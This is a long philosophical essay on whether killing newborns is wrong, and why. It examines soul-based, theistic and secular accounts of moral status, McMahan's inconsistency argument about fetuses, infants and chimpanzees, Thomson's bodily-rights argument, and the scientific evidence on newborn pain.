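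These cases show that a soul is neither necessary nor sufficient for some moral status, but they do not quite settle the question about newborns. It may be wrong to kill adult namuhs because they can think and plan, which newborns cannot do. Someone could also say that a soul adds nothing to a plant but a great deal to a creature that already feels.

A better test is to imagine two newborns with identical bodies and sensations, the same parents waiting to take them home, and the same life ahead. One has a soul and the other does not. Anyone who thinks only the soul gives a baby more protection than a dog must say that killing the second baby would be no worse than killing a dog. I doubt many believers would say this, and any who did would still have to explain what a soul would have done for the child.

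The soul might matter because it enables its owner to think, love and choose. But then these capacities are what matter, and a being that had them without a soul would matter just as much. Newborns cannot yet use them, so the soul does not help with the original difficulty. If the soul instead matters apart from any capacity it gives, it is like the soul of a tnalp, and it is hard to see why anyone should care about it. This dilemma does not depend on whether souls exist.

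Many Thomists think a baby's soul has the power to reason before the baby can use it. They distinguish several levels of capacity. A woman who has never studied Finnish cannot speak it, but she can learn it. A newborn cannot yet learn Finnish, but it can develop the ability to learn languages. Thomists hold that these abilities depend on a root capacity, which a dog lacks and a human being has for as long as it exists. A rational soul would carry this capacity from the start, so the baby would already have what matters for moral status.

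This reply separates babies from dogs, but an atheist can do the same with biology, and a baby namuh would have the same root capacity without a soul. The soul would make a difference only for a baby whose brain can never support reasoning. A Thomist could say that this baby has the root capacity but that the damage blocks it for life, whereas an atheist who relies on biology may have to say that the baby lacks it. The Thomist's answer would be an advantage for anyone who wants to protect every infant equally. But we would still need to know why a capacity that can never have an effect in this life should matter as much as one that an adult uses every day.

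McMahan's later work on infanticide suggests another reason to think that moral status depends on the capacity for reason rather than on having a soul. In *Infanticide and moral consistency*, McMahan (2013) imagines a series of animals, starting with a chimpanzee that has one distinctively human gene and ending with a human being that has one distinctively chimpanzee gene. If all human beings and no other animals have souls, then somewhere in the series an animal with a soul must come right after an almost identical one without a soul. A believer would probably say that souls first appear where the brain becomes able to support reason, but that means looking for the capacity first and then assigning the soul to match.

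### Killing someone who survives

Most people who believe in souls also believe that souls survive death. Corcoran points out that, on every dualist theory Christian philosophers currently offer, the soul can outlive the body, and the person can survive with it. Moreland and Rae hold that this does happen, writing that the soul at death "goes to be with God (or to be separated from him)" (quoted in DTS Voice, a site of Dallas Theological Seminary). If so, neither abortion nor infanticide ends a person's existence, and a dualist cannot condemn either on the grounds that it destroys a person.

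Ganssle replies that this is true of every murder, and equally true for Christians like Corcoran who expect a bodily resurrection, yet nobody thinks it makes murder acceptable. Killing ends a person's earthly life, which has value of its own, even if it is not the only or highest value.

That is a fair answer, but it leaves open how much an infant loses. Peter Singer has asked why people think that human life on earth is worth far more than an animal's because humans have an eternity to follow. The opposite seems at least as plausible, since the animal's life on earth is all it will ever have. Some Christians have reasoned the same way. Cardinal Bellarmine is said to have let vermin bite him because he had heaven to look forward to and they had only this life. C. S. Lewis argued that hurting animals is harder to justify if they have no souls, because nothing can make up for their pain later.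 If this reasoning applies to killing as well as to pain, then a baby with an immortal soul loses less by dying than a dog does, because the baby's life continues after death.

If a newborn has a soul, how bad it is to kill the baby depends greatly on what happens to it after death. The historian W. E. H. Lecky, whom Sencerz quotes, wrote that early and medieval Christians were most moved by the fact that murdered infants commonly died unbaptised, which they thought meant damnation. On that view, having a soul makes killing an unbaptised baby almost unimaginably bad. But many Christians now reject the belief that unbaptised infants are damned. Kerring, a pseudonymous philosopher, argues in *The Afterlife Dilemma* (2022) that no perfectly good God would make billions of beings who never made a choice suffer eternally. Kerring quotes a Catholic document which concedes that people find it increasingly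 difficult to call God just and merciful if he excludes infants from eternal happiness.

If infants go to heaven instead, an early death looks like a gain. Kerring imagines a Christian in a lifeboat who can reach only one of two drowning people. One will go to heaven if he dies. The other will go to hell, but might later find salvation if he lives. Surely the Christian should rescue the second. Kerring uses this to argue that Christians who think fetuses go straight to heaven should not make preventing abortion a top priority. The same reasoning applies to newborns if they also go to heaven. The lifeboat case shows that a baby's death would be much less of a misfortune than an unsaved adult's, which is the reverse of what people expect belief in souls to imply. It doesn't show that anyone may kill a baby, because it concerns only whom to rescue.

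In the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, some suicidal people in Lutheran parts of northern Europe acted on this reasoning by killing a young child in order to be executed. They believed that suicide led to hell, but that a murderer could repent before execution and that the child would go to heaven. The killings were common enough that in 1767 Denmark stopped executing people who had murdered for this purpose.

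Christians have condemned killing infants, so they must have some other account of why it is wrong. One account, which Corcoran suggests, is that God means each human person to be a soul and a body together, and killing separates them. Corcoran doesn't believe in such souls, but he thinks a materialist can similarly say that God means every human organism to become a person. On his view, killing is wrong even though God will later raise the dead. If Corcoran made a table and his son destroyed it, the son would have done wrong even if Corcoran could and would restore it.

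The son wrongs his father, not the table. If killing a baby were wrong only because it frustrates God's plans, the baby, like the table, would have no moral status.

The other account is that killing can wrong someone without harming them. A surgeon who operates on a woman after she has refused wrongs her even if the operation saves her life. But he wrongs her by overriding her decision, and a baby has made none. Parents and doctors regularly decide for babies, and painful surgery does not wrong a baby who benefits from it. If death sends a baby to eternal happiness, it is not obvious why killing it would wrong it. The usual religious answer is that only God may decide when a life ends. This explains the wrong by God's authority, which would apply equally to a baby without a soul. A believer could insist that the baby has a right not to be killed, whatever happens after death. This is coherent,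 but it doesn't explain why the baby has that right, and immortality cannot be the reason.

Sencerz also considers the idea that we must act well because our own souls face heaven or hell. He thinks this belief can strengthen people's motives for doing what they should do anyway, but that it creates no new obligations. Someone who fears hell for killing a baby already thinks that killing babies is wrong.

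### God's love instead of a soul

The Christian philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff thinks that nobody has explained the worth of infants without God, but his own explanation does not rely on souls. He developed it in *Justice: Rights and Wrongs* (2008) and summarised it in a lecture, *Can Human Rights Survive Secularization?* (2009). He starts from the idea that people have rights because they have worth, and that some ways of treating them do not befit that worth. To explain human rights, he thinks we need to find something that all human beings have, that no animal has, and that gives each human being more worth than any animal.

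The usual secular candidate for what gives someone moral status, which goes back to Kant, is the capacity to act for reasons. But some of the higher mammals seem to have that capacity. We could instead require the capacity to form, follow and revise a plan for one's life. This excludes chimpanzees, but it also excludes people with advanced dementia. We could include them by counting anyone who has or used to have the capacity, but infants never had it. We could add anyone who will have it if they mature, but some people with severe mental impairments from birth never will. So we end up counting anyone who belongs to a species whose properly formed members develop the capacity.

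Every human being belongs to a species with members who can make plans, but Wolterstorff thinks this gives them very little worth. Some animals can actually act for reasons, which seems more impressive than belonging to such a species. He compares the search for a standard to a seesaw. If we raise the standard to exclude animals, we lose some human beings, and if we stretch it to include those human beings, some animals look more impressive.

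Wolterstorff raises the same doubt about human nature. A car that will not run has the same design as one that runs well, but he would rather have a working Ford than a broken BMW. He also applies the test to the Christian teaching that God made human beings in his image. If the image consists in capacities such as reason, infants do not have it. If it consists in having a nature that would include those capacities when working properly, it does not give infants enough worth. The root capacity that Thomists attribute to the soul seems open to the same objection, though Wolterstorff does not discuss it here.

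Wolterstorff argues that human beings have worth because God loves each of them, permanently and equally. Being loved takes no ability, so a newborn or a severely disabled child can have this worth as fully as anyone. It does not depend on having a soul, since God could love a baby made entirely of matter, and an infant with a soul would have no special worth if God were indifferent to it. If Wolterstorff is right, people who stop believing in God lose their best reason for thinking that infants have full moral status, but people who stop believing only in souls do not.

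Critics doubted that love could do this. Redmond (2017), in *Against Wolterstorff's Theistic Attempt to Ground Human Rights*, explains how Wolterstorff's account changed. He originally had in mind the kind of love that a boy called Nathan has for an ugly stuffed animal. Nathan knows that other toys are nicer, but he is attached to this one. But someone who rips up the toy wrongs Nathan, not the toy. Wolterstorff came to agree that God's attachment would explain only why harming a human being wrongs God, which is the problem Corcoran's table raised.

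Wolterstorff then proposed that God wants to be friends with human beings, and compared God to a good king who chooses some of his subjects as friends. Wolterstorff thinks this honour gives the subjects new worth, because others can now wrong them in a new way, for instance by sneering at it. Redmond replies that if a man wins a car and an acquaintance sneers "Big deal!", the acquaintance wrongs him too, but because the man already mattered, not because winning the car increased his worth as a human being.

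Jordan Wessling has pressed a version of the puzzle from Plato's *Euthyphro* against Wolterstorff. If God loves babies because of something about them, then that feature may be what gives them worth. If he loves them for no reason, he could as easily have chosen to love crocodiles. Redmond suggests on Wolterstorff's behalf that God's choice is not arbitrary, because human beings have the potential for friendship with God and crocodiles do not. But secular philosophers also appeal to a baby's potential.

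None of this answers Wolterstorff's criticism of secular accounts, which would stand even if his own account failed. That criticism is a strong argument against basing rights on what a being can do, but a weaker one against views based on something else, such as what a baby would lose by dying or its ties to other people. The seesaw also depends on the assumption that a being's protection should match how impressive it is, but we usually think it is as wrong to kill a dull man as a brilliant one.

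Wolterstorff says only that no adequate secular explanation exists at present, and that one might still appear. He worries that respect for severely impaired people will wear away if most citizens cannot explain it. The Dish's *A Necessary God* (2009) quotes the political theorist Simone Chambers, who objects that he gives no evidence for this and ignores what secular people say and do.

### What scripture says about infants

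If no observation can show that babies have better souls than dogs, believers need some other authority. For Jews and Christians, the obvious one is the Bible. McMahan, who calls the soul an "occult property" that science cannot detect, argues that the Bible gives uncertain support to a ban on killing infants. In the first book of Samuel, the prophet passes on God's order to destroy the Amalekites, "man and woman, infant and suckling". In Ezekiel, God sends men through Jerusalem to kill old and young, including little children. McMahan cites similar passages in Numbers, Deuteronomy and the second book of Kings.

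These passages are a serious problem for anyone who thinks God has forbidden all killing of infants. They are weaker evidence that infants have a lower status than adults, because the same orders cover adults. A believer can say that God may take any life he gave and that no human may do so without his command. Other passages, in Leviticus and Jeremiah for example, condemn parents who sacrifice their children. But this defence again rests on what God permits, not on infants having souls.

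### From equal worth to souls

Some philosophers argue in the opposite direction, taking the special worth of human beings as evidence for the soul, because they are surer of that worth than of any theory about what human beings are. Scriptorium Daily's *Human Persons and Equal Rights* similarly argues that equal human value is hard or impossible to justify on a naturalist view, and fits better with the doctrine that we bear God's image. Ganssle is torn about this method. He thinks that arguing from ethics to metaphysics can be like walking backwards, but he is more certain that torturing a baby for fun is wrong than that dualism is true, and it seems reasonable to start from what we know best.

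Harrison (2016) gives the most careful version in *A Moral Argument for Substance Dualism*. He assumes that objective moral truths exist and that our clearest, most widely shared moral intuitions are a fairly reliable guide to them. It seems obvious to him that we matter in a way that does not depend on the value of our experiences. For example, he did not deserve less respect on the morning he stubbed his toe, and people still matter while they are unconscious.

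Harrison then asks us to imagine finding that we have no bodies. We look in the mirror and see only the wall behind us, and we can glide through doors. It would still be wrong for others to break their promises to us. So whatever has this worth seems to be something that could exist without a body, and he thinks the simplest explanation is that it is not physical.

Harrison considers the obvious alternative, that what matters is being able to have experiences, whether a brain or a soul has them. He calls this needlessly complicated, and compares it to a detective explaining one trail of bloody footprints by two killers in identical shoes. I don't think the comparison works. A promise binds you whether you wrote it down or said it aloud, and we don't conclude that promises must consist of some third thing that is neither ink nor sound. Our intuitions about bodiless people suggest that having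 a body is not what makes us matter, but they are weak evidence about whether we are bodies.

In any case, Harrison's argument gives newborns no special protection, because it is about beings that have experiences, including dogs. He leaves open how much worth each being has, and allows that perhaps only beings capable of certain kinds of experience have a great deal. To infer that babies have souls from their equal worth, someone would have to show that a soul would explain that worth and that nothing else could. The dilemma about capacities is a reason to doubt that a soul would explain it.

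### Souls and the law

Even a sound argument from souls might be a poor basis for law. The American philosopher John Rawls held that citizens of a free society, who will always disagree about religion, should settle basic questions of justice by reasons that others could reasonably accept. A ban on infanticide affects everyone, including people who do not believe in souls and cannot check whether an infant has one. Strange Notions, a Catholic website, similarly argues that atheists cannot engage with arguments about abortion that depend on whether the unborn have souls, whether they oppose or defend it.

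Critics of Rawls reply that religious citizens should be free to give their real reasons, as many opponents of the slave trade did. Secular claims about moral status are also controversial, and nobody can prove that self-awareness or a valuable future is what matters. But people who disagree about the importance of self-awareness can at least study whether babies have it, whereas no study could show whether a baby's soul is better than a cat's.

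The objection applies to the soul as a public justification and does not show that the belief is false. It also doesn't threaten the ban on killing infants, because people can agree on a law for different reasons. Wolterstorff, who would like citizens to share a single explanation of human rights, describes how the people who drafted the United Nations human rights declarations disagreed about the basis of human dignity and decided to leave it out. The Universal Declaration of 1948 states that all human beings are born free and equal in dignity and rights, without giving a reason.

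## Why newborns are the hard case for secular accounts

If a soul does not explain why killing a newborn is wrong, something else about the baby or its situation has to. Secular philosophers find this harder to explain than why killing an adult is wrong. Most adults want to go on living and have plans that death would ruin, but a newborn has no plans. Most people also have firm views about fetuses and animals that are hard to reconcile with the belief that a newborn matters as much as an adult.

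In his 2007 article *Infanticide*, McMahan answered a reviewer who had accused him of "evil thoughts" for asking whether killing an infant could ever be permissible. The reviewer thought we should reject any moral theory that prompts such thoughts. McMahan replied that widely shared beliefs prompt the same thoughts without any theory.

### Four beliefs that do not fit together

His argument turns on four beliefs that many people hold at once:

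1. Newborn babies, including premature ones, have full moral status.
2. A being's moral status depends on its own properties, not on where it is or how other people feel about it.
3. Chimpanzees do not have full moral status.
4. It is sometimes permissible to kill a fetus that could survive outside the womb, for reasons that would not justify killing an adult.

English law reflects the last belief by setting no time limit on abortion when there is a substantial risk that the child would be seriously disabled.

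When McMahan returned to the subject in 2013, some babies born slightly before 22 weeks had survived, and some pregnancies last longer than nine months. So for about four months of development, a human being could be either a fetus or an infant. A fetus in the womb and a baby in an incubator could have equally developed brains and bodies. If the baby has full moral status, then by the second belief the fetus has it too. But then it is hard to see how a diagnosis that would not justify killing an adult could justify killing the fetus.

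McMahan illustrates the oddity with the American ban on "partial-birth" abortion, passed in 2003. In a breech delivery, the ban applies once any part of the fetus's trunk past the navel is outside the mother's body. He thinks it silly to suppose that anything morally important depends on whether the navel is showing. He also expects the conflict to get worse if doctors learn to keep a 20-week fetus alive in an incubator, because most people will refuse to let anyone kill it there while still accepting the abortion of an identical fetus with a serious defect.

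Comparing newborns with chimpanzees raises a problem for the first three beliefs. If a child could survive only with an organ from a chimpanzee, almost everyone would let surgeons kill the chimpanzee, but hardly anyone would let them kill a healthy newborn for the same purpose. McMahan's students usually justify the distinction between people and animals by citing abilities such as self-consciousness and free will. But, as Coyne also noted, newborns have no mental abilities that exceed those of an adult chimpanzee.

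The conflict over chimpanzees is weaker than the one over fetuses, though, because a newborn has properties that a chimpanzee lacks, such as being human. The first three beliefs contradict each other only if none of those properties matters morally. McMahan thinks none does, but many philosophers disagree.

The comparisons of newborns with fetuses and with animals support different conclusions. Rini (2013), in *Of course the baby should live*, accuses Giubilini and Minerva of mixing up two arguments, one that newborns have the same status as fetuses and another that newborns are not persons, whatever we think about fetuses. The comparison with fetuses can show only that the two have the same status, not what that status is. Showing that newborns have a lower status than adults requires the comparison with animals or something like it.

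### What it costs to give one up

Someone could give up the fourth belief and oppose killing any viable fetus. A woman who learned in the seventh month that her fetus had a grave abnormality would then have to give birth to it. People who accept this, or who oppose all abortion, still have to explain why surgeons may kill a chimpanzee, but not a newborn, to save a child.

Giving up the third belief would mean protecting chimpanzees as firmly as babies. Surgeons could not take a chimpanzee's heart to save a dying child, and the same reasoning might extend to pigs and dogs, whose minds are also more advanced than a newborn's in many ways.

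If we give up the second belief, a baby's moral status could depend on having been born or on the people who love it. But then we need to explain why moving a few inches at birth could change what someone may do to a baby, or why a baby nobody loves should be just as safe.

McMahan gives up the first belief and accepts that infanticide could be permissible in some cases, though he thinks those cases would be rare. Killing a healthy baby usually deprives it of a much longer and better life than a chimpanzee would lose. Once a baby is born, other people can look after it, so the reasons for killing it are seldom as strong as some of the reasons for abortion.

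But his own examples show how far this could go. In the Selfish Abortion, a woman learns in her sixth month that staying pregnant will leave her with moderate chronic pain for life. The fetus is healthy and probably viable, but a caesarean would be riskier than an abortion and would disfigure her. She also doubts that she wants to be a parent, so she has an abortion. In the Altruistic Abortion, a woman at the same stage has a three-year-old who will die within days without a transplant. The fetus's organs could save that child and three others in the same hospital.

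Anyone who accepts the Selfish Abortion has some reason to accept the Altruistic Abortion, since saving four children is a much better reason than avoiding moderate pain. And if a viable fetus has the same status as a premature baby, it becomes hard to explain why surgeons may not kill a premature baby to save four children. Some people would say it is worse to use a fetus as a source of organs than to remove it as an obstacle. That distinction might rule out the Altruistic Abortion, but only if fetuses have a status that forbids using them in this way, which most people do not think chimpanzees have.

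Robinson (2025), in *Abortion, Infanticide, and the Wrongness of Killing*, proposes a less drastic way to give up the first belief. He suggests that infants may not yet have a right to life, because they lack the self-awareness that Singer and the philosopher Michael Tooley think it requires. But they may still have rights over their own bodies, which killing them would seriously violate. Robinson sees no obvious reason why such rights would require long-term goals, and he finds it plausible that they begin at birth, when the baby's body separates from its mother's. This is promising, but a dog also has a body of its own, so Robinson needs to explain why a baby's bodily rights are so much stronger than a dog's, which is close to the original problem.

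### Thomson's argument about a woman's body

Judith Jarvis Thomson's *A Defense of Abortion* (1971) offers a way to accept many abortions without lowering the status of newborns. Thomson asks you to imagine waking up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected your kidneys to a famous violinist, who will die unless you stay connected to him for nine months. The violinist has full moral status, but Thomson thinks you may unplug yourself because his right to life does not give him a right to use your body. She argues that a woman may likewise end a pregnancy even if the fetus matters as much as she does. A newborn no longer occupies its mother's body, so Thomson's argument does not justify killing it.

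McMahan replies that Thomson's argument justifies removing a fetus, not killing it. Removing a fetus before viability kills it, but a viable fetus can usually be removed alive. Thomson would agree, since she says that if the violinist somehow survived being unplugged, you would have no right to cut his throat. Her argument therefore does not support ending a pregnancy in the seventh month because the fetus has a serious abnormality. A woman who does so usually wants the child not to live, so delivering it alive would not achieve her aim.

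The argument may still cover some late abortions. Live delivery can be more dangerous, painful or disfiguring than abortion, and McMahan accepts that a woman's rights might justify killing the fetus if the harm to her were great enough. The Selfish Abortion is a borderline case. If the fetus has full moral status, the harm probably has to be severe, since hardly anyone thinks we may kill an innocent adult to avoid a scar.

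Some philosophers who oppose abortion think that Thomson's argument fails even before viability, because it would justify killing newborns too. They imagine a tornado that drops a man and a stranger's baby on the roof of a damaged building, with the baby on the man's lap. The baby's wriggling is about to bring the roof down. If the man stays still, he will break the baby's fall but suffer as much pain as in childbirth, followed by nine months of discomfort like that of pregnancy. If he turns over, the baby will hit the ground first and die, and he will be unhurt. The baby has no right to be on his body, but surely he may not turn over.

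This case is less like pregnancy than it looks. The man who turns over puts the baby between himself and the ground, which is closer to using it as a shield than to unplugging the violinist. The same philosophers give a better example, in which a woman gives birth in a remote place with no formula and nobody else to nurse the baby. To keep the baby alive, she must breastfeed around the clock, which is painful and exhausting. Almost everyone would say that she is obliged to do it. If so, a baby's need can give it a claim on its mother's body. A defender of Thomson could reply that pregnancy is a greater burden than nursing, or that a mother has duties to a newborn that she did not have to the fetus. The second reply raises again the question of whether birth makes a moral difference.

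### The argument in reverse

These opponents of abortion accept much of McMahan's reasoning but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that four other common defences of abortion would also permit killing some newborns: that a ban burdens only women, that an early fetus is not viable, that it is not yet conscious, and that it is part of the mother's body. They conclude that all four fail, because killing newborns is wrong.

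Viability is the easiest of these criteria to attack, since conjoined twins who could not survive separation have full moral status. One argument against consciousness as the threshold involves a single dose of a life-saving drug and two fetuses that need it. One became conscious yesterday and the other will become conscious tomorrow. It seems reasonable to toss a coin, which suggests that the start of consciousness does not matter much. But someone who thinks moral status grows gradually with the mind would also toss a coin, because a fetus's mind develops very little in two days.

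McMahan and these critics agree that the usual beliefs are inconsistent but disagree about which one to drop, and the inconsistency alone cannot settle that.

In *The common premise for uncommon conclusions*, the philosopher C. A. J. Coady thinks that Giubilini and Minerva make the same mistake as someone at the opposite extreme, Charles Camosy, a Catholic theologian who opposes both abortion and infanticide. Both sides hold that an embryo a few minutes old has the same right to life as a newborn baby. Giubilini and Minerva conclude that neither has this right, while Camosy concludes that both do. Coady finds the shared premise deeply implausible, and says that ordinary people are astonished to hear that disposing of such an embryo is as bad as killing a week-old baby.

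Coady doubts that strong opponents of abortion really believe it either. Many fertilised eggs die naturally, and nobody treats these deaths as a disaster like an earthquake. Catholic authorities have never asked for burial rites for early miscarriages. Coady also thinks that both sides slide too easily between a potential human being and an actual one, since a potential champion is not yet a champion, just as a decoy duck is not a duck.

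These are good reasons not to equate embryos with babies, but they do not answer McMahan's comparison between a viable fetus and a premature baby. Coady thinks that an advanced fetus differs greatly from an embryo. He finds it more plausible to look for a change in moral significance when the physical structures for sensation and thought are in place, which some writers put towards the end of the second trimester. His position is consistent if he also opposes most abortions after that point, but it could exclude a baby kept alive at 20 weeks.

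Coady also says that philosophers have consistently underrated very young infants, who show signs of sociability and complex awareness. That may be true, but he does not show that infants' abilities surpass an adult chimpanzee's. His argument for protecting newborns relies mainly on the kind of being they are. A baby is an immature member of a kind whose adults reason and act morally, while an adult chimpanzee will never do either.

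### Whether we may start from the wrongness of infanticide

Perhaps we don't need to explain why killing babies is wrong. If we are surer that it is wrong than we are of any philosophical premise, we might reject any premise that implies otherwise. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher, held a similar view about executing the innocent. She did not want to argue with anyone who thought in advance that it might be an option, because such a person "shows a corrupt mind".

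Robert George, a legal philosopher at Princeton, calls the defence of infanticide "moral madness", by which he means a moral failure, not an illness. In *Infanticide and madness* (2013), he compares it to a clever modern argument that certain people would be better off as slaves, which he would also call madness. BioEdge's *Is advocating infanticide "madness"?* quotes him as saying that it "should be plain to see" that killing an infant because nobody wants it is evil. He allows that people can more easily be mistaken about a child hidden in the womb.

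Camosy agrees that infanticide is wrong but does not think it is mad to deny that newborns are persons. In Catholic Moral Theology's *More Ethicists Come Out in Support of Infanticide (UPDATED)*, he points out that millions of people think a fetus is not a person because it is not rational or self-aware. He argues that if this view of the fetus is not mad, neither is the same view of a newborn. He adds that someone can support abortion rights without holding this view of the fetus, for instance by relying on a woman's right over her body.

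Wesley Smith objected to Camosy's courtesy and called for scathing opposition instead. "Treat the unrespectable respectfully, and you make it respectable", he wrote in *Treating infanticide respectfully makes it respectable* (Center for Bioethics and Culture, 2012). Smith may be right about how public opinion changes, but this has no bearing on whether the arguments for infanticide are sound.

Defenders of infanticide have appealed to Socrates, who thought that people should examine even their most important beliefs. They warn that a belief about abortion or infanticide is often tied to other beliefs, which makes it harder to consider the arguments calmly. A Catholic who began to doubt it, for example, might have to doubt the authority of the Church as well. George accepts more of this case for open inquiry than his language suggests. In his response to Camosy, he says that good people have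 defended monstrous things, that he could himself be wrong about what is monstrous, and that everyone therefore has an interest in hearing the other side. He would not refuse someone an academic job for defending infanticide, or even slavery.

How much weight the conviction should carry remains in dispute. Wilson (2012), in *Why Is Infanticide Worse Than Abortion?*, calls it "banging the table" to assert that the difference between a fetus and a newborn is obvious. Most parents do feel differently about their baby after birth, but it doesn't follow that they are right to. Wilson is more sympathetic to people who think that noticing the fragility of a baby's life comes before any argument. He doubts that philosophers can easily express this, and quotes Tolstoy's description of a father's wonder at his newborn son.

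McMahan says we should initially presume that our conviction about infanticide is right and revise our views on abortion instead. One of his reasons is that people have condemned infanticide more widely and consistently than they have accepted late abortion. This reason is less persuasive because many Greeks and Romans left newborns to die. But he also thinks our intuitions about infants are confused, and his main evidence is what we let doctors do.

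McMahan was once consulted about a woman whose fetus had Down's syndrome and a heart condition that would be fatal within a year without surgery. He recalls that the operation had about a 70% chance of success. The parents opposed abortion but wanted to refuse the surgery. The rest of the hospital's ethics committee, which included doctors, a nurse, a priest, a rabbi and a lawyer, found the refusal acceptable. McMahan objected that nobody would let a two-year-old die of a similar condition. He concludes that most of us believe, without admitting it, that infants have a lower status than older children.

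His chart shows how the pattern varies. It records whether ordinary morality specially forbids ending a life, or letting it end, to escape a burden or to use the victim for someone else's benefit. It leaves out mercy killing and self-defence.

| Victim | To escape a burden, ordinary morality | To use the victim, ordinary morality |
|---|---|---|
| Older child or adult | forbids killing and letting die | forbids killing and letting die |
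| Infant | forbids killing only | forbids killing and letting die |
| Fetus | forbids neither | forbids killing and letting die |
| Animal | forbids neither | forbids neither |

Infants are the only humans whom people think they may let die, but not kill, to escape a burden. The general difference between killing and letting die does not explain this, since it seems to matter much less for fetuses and older children. Most people would be horrified if a mother let her six-year-old with Down's syndrome die of an easily curable illness because he was hard to care for.

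McMahan has a second reason for caution. When he describes the Altruistic Abortion to students first, most say it is wrong, but when they consider the Selfish Abortion first, most accept both. This is only classroom experience, and he reports no numbers, but a judgement that changes with the order of the examples is not a secure starting point.

Neither observation shows that infanticide is permissible. The committee may have been wrong to let the baby die, perhaps because of prejudice against disabled people. And the students changed their minds about using a fetus's organs, not about killing a newborn.

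### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

Most moral philosophers would count the conviction as evidence but allow other evidence to outweigh it. John Rawls gave this method its name, reflective equilibrium. We begin with judgements that we make calmly and confidently, look for principles that would explain them, and revise whichever we trust less when the two conflict. We stop, for the time being, when the judgements and principles fit together. Rawls thought we could treat some judgements, such as that racial discrimination is unjust, as provisional fixed points that any acceptable principle must fit.

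Peter Singer objected that the method may only make our prejudices consistent, and suggested that many of our particular judgements come from religions we have discarded. This is close to Coyne's explanation of why people oppose infanticide. But the same suspicion applies to our willingness to kill animals, which the Bible also encourages. If we distrusted every judgement with a religious past, we would have to doubt that killing animals is acceptable as well as that killing infants is wrong.

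The method does let someone use the wrongness of infanticide as a premise, but the premise must be stated carefully. Nearly everyone is confident that it is gravely wrong to kill a healthy baby because its parents do not want it. Far fewer people are as confident that a newborn has the same moral status as an adult, and the way we treat sick infants suggests that many do not believe it. McMahan can accept the first judgement in almost every real case while denying the second. Someone who wants to use the conviction against him therefore needs a case where denying equal status could change whether the killing is wrong, such as killing one healthy newborn to save several older children with its organs. Most people would condemn that as firmly as they condemn killing an adult for the same purpose.

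## Sentience and the interest in not suffering

Even philosophers who deny that newborns have a right to life usually think we should not hurt them without good reason. *Beyond Infanticide* (Rodger, Blackshaw and Miller 2018) notes that Giubilini and Minerva, who would permit the killing of healthy newborns, still give them a right not to suffer unnecessary pain. The usual reason is that newborns are sentient, meaning they can have experiences that feel good or bad. Sentience is a modest basis for moral status, and newborns very probably have it, but it gives us a much stronger reason not to hurt them than not to kill them.

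### How pain gives a being interests

A nurse pricks a baby's heel to take blood. If the baby feels pain, the pain is bad for the baby while it lasts, so the baby has an interest in avoiding it. If such interests matter for the baby's own sake, the nurse needs a good reason for the prick, such as testing for a disease.

A baby doesn't need a soul, a word for pain, or any idea of itself as someone with a past and a future to have an interest in not suffering. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that interests must be made up of wishes, desires and hopes. That sounds more demanding, but a baby who screams in pain seems to want the pain to stop.

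Like the argument from souls, this argument needs a moral premise, namely that a being's interests matter. This premise is easier to accept than the one about souls, because anyone who has burned a hand knows what is bad about pain.

The argument also works only if the baby can feel something. Nerves can detect an injury and trigger a reflex without any feeling, a process called nociception. Until the 1980s, many doctors believed newborns had nociception but no conscious pain.

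### Surgery without anaesthesia

Some surgeons acted on that belief. *Pediatric Perioperative Stress Responses and Anesthesia*, a medical review, cites a 1980s report which found that 77% of newborns who had surgery to close a blood vessel near the heart received only a muscle relaxant, or a muscle relaxant with nitrous oxide. Muscle relaxants paralyse a patient without dulling pain, and nitrous oxide is a weak anaesthetic. McGrath (2013), in *Why is pain in children ignored?*, says that even many academic hospitals performed open-heart surgery on infants with only a drug to keep them still.

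People disagree about how common it was for babies to have surgery without anaesthetic. In a 1991 letter to the Los Angeles Times, *Search for Relief From Pain*, the assistant director of a newborn unit in California called it "totally baseless" to say that almost all premature babies had until recently undergone surgery without any anaesthetic.

Some doctors withheld the drugs because they thought that a newborn's brain was too undeveloped to feel much pain, or that the baby would not remember it. Others feared that strong opiates would harm a fragile patient. That fear was reasonable, but the argument about memory was bad. If a surgeon operated on a conscious woman and then erased her memory of it, she would still have suffered.

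A small trial and a mother's campaign changed the practice. The anaesthetist Kanwaljeet Anand led the trial, *Randomised trial of fentanyl anaesthesia in preterm babies undergoing surgery* (1987). Sixteen premature babies had the blood-vessel operation with nitrous oxide and a muscle relaxant, and eight also received fentanyl, a powerful opioid. The babies without fentanyl had higher levels of stress hormones and more complications. Jill Lawson began the campaign after her premature son Jeffrey had open-heart surgery without anaesthesia and later died. After hospital staff rebuffed her many letters, the Washington Post published her story, and dozens of other reports followed. In September 1987 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended painkillers for newborns during surgery, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Painkillers Recommended for Surgery on Premature Babies*.

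The trial gave doctors a good reason to use anaesthesia, but it did not prove that newborns feel pain, because a body can release stress hormones without conscious experience.

### Evidence from the brain

Brain scans give more direct evidence of what babies feel. In *fMRI reveals neural activity overlap between adult and infant pain*, Goksan, Hartley and colleagues (2015) scanned ten healthy newborns less than a week old and ten adults while pressing a pinprick device against one foot. The pricks activated 20 brain regions in adults. Eighteen of those regions were also active in the babies, including the anterior cingulate cortex, whose activity in adults closely tracks how unpleasant a pain feels. The babies also seemed more sensitive, since a light prick activated 14% of the newborn brain but less than 1% of the adult brain. This could be partly because babies have thinner skin.

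The two inactive regions were the amygdala, which has a role in fear, and the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps people anticipate what will happen next. Goksan and colleagues think that newborns may therefore lack some of what makes pain bad for adults. The babies' brain responses also did not rise reliably as the prick got harder. The researchers stress that inferring an experience from a scan is speculative. They infer pain in newborns by analogy with adults, who say they are in pain when they have this pattern of activity.

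The most sceptical recent evidence about newborn pain comes from Jones, Batalle and colleagues (2025), in *Differential maturation of the brain networks*. They used scans of 372 babies, many of them premature, and 98 adults to measure how strongly 12 brain regions involved in pain were connected to each other. The babies were asleep and were not exposed to anything painful. Connections involved in sensing where and how much something hurts reached adult strength at 34 to 36 weeks, counted from the mother's last period, and those that make pain unpleasant reached it at 36 to 38 weeks. Connections within the prefrontal cortex, which helps adults interpret pain, were still weak at full term. Jones and colleagues conclude that newborns may have no conscious awareness of a painful event, although it could still leave unconscious memories.

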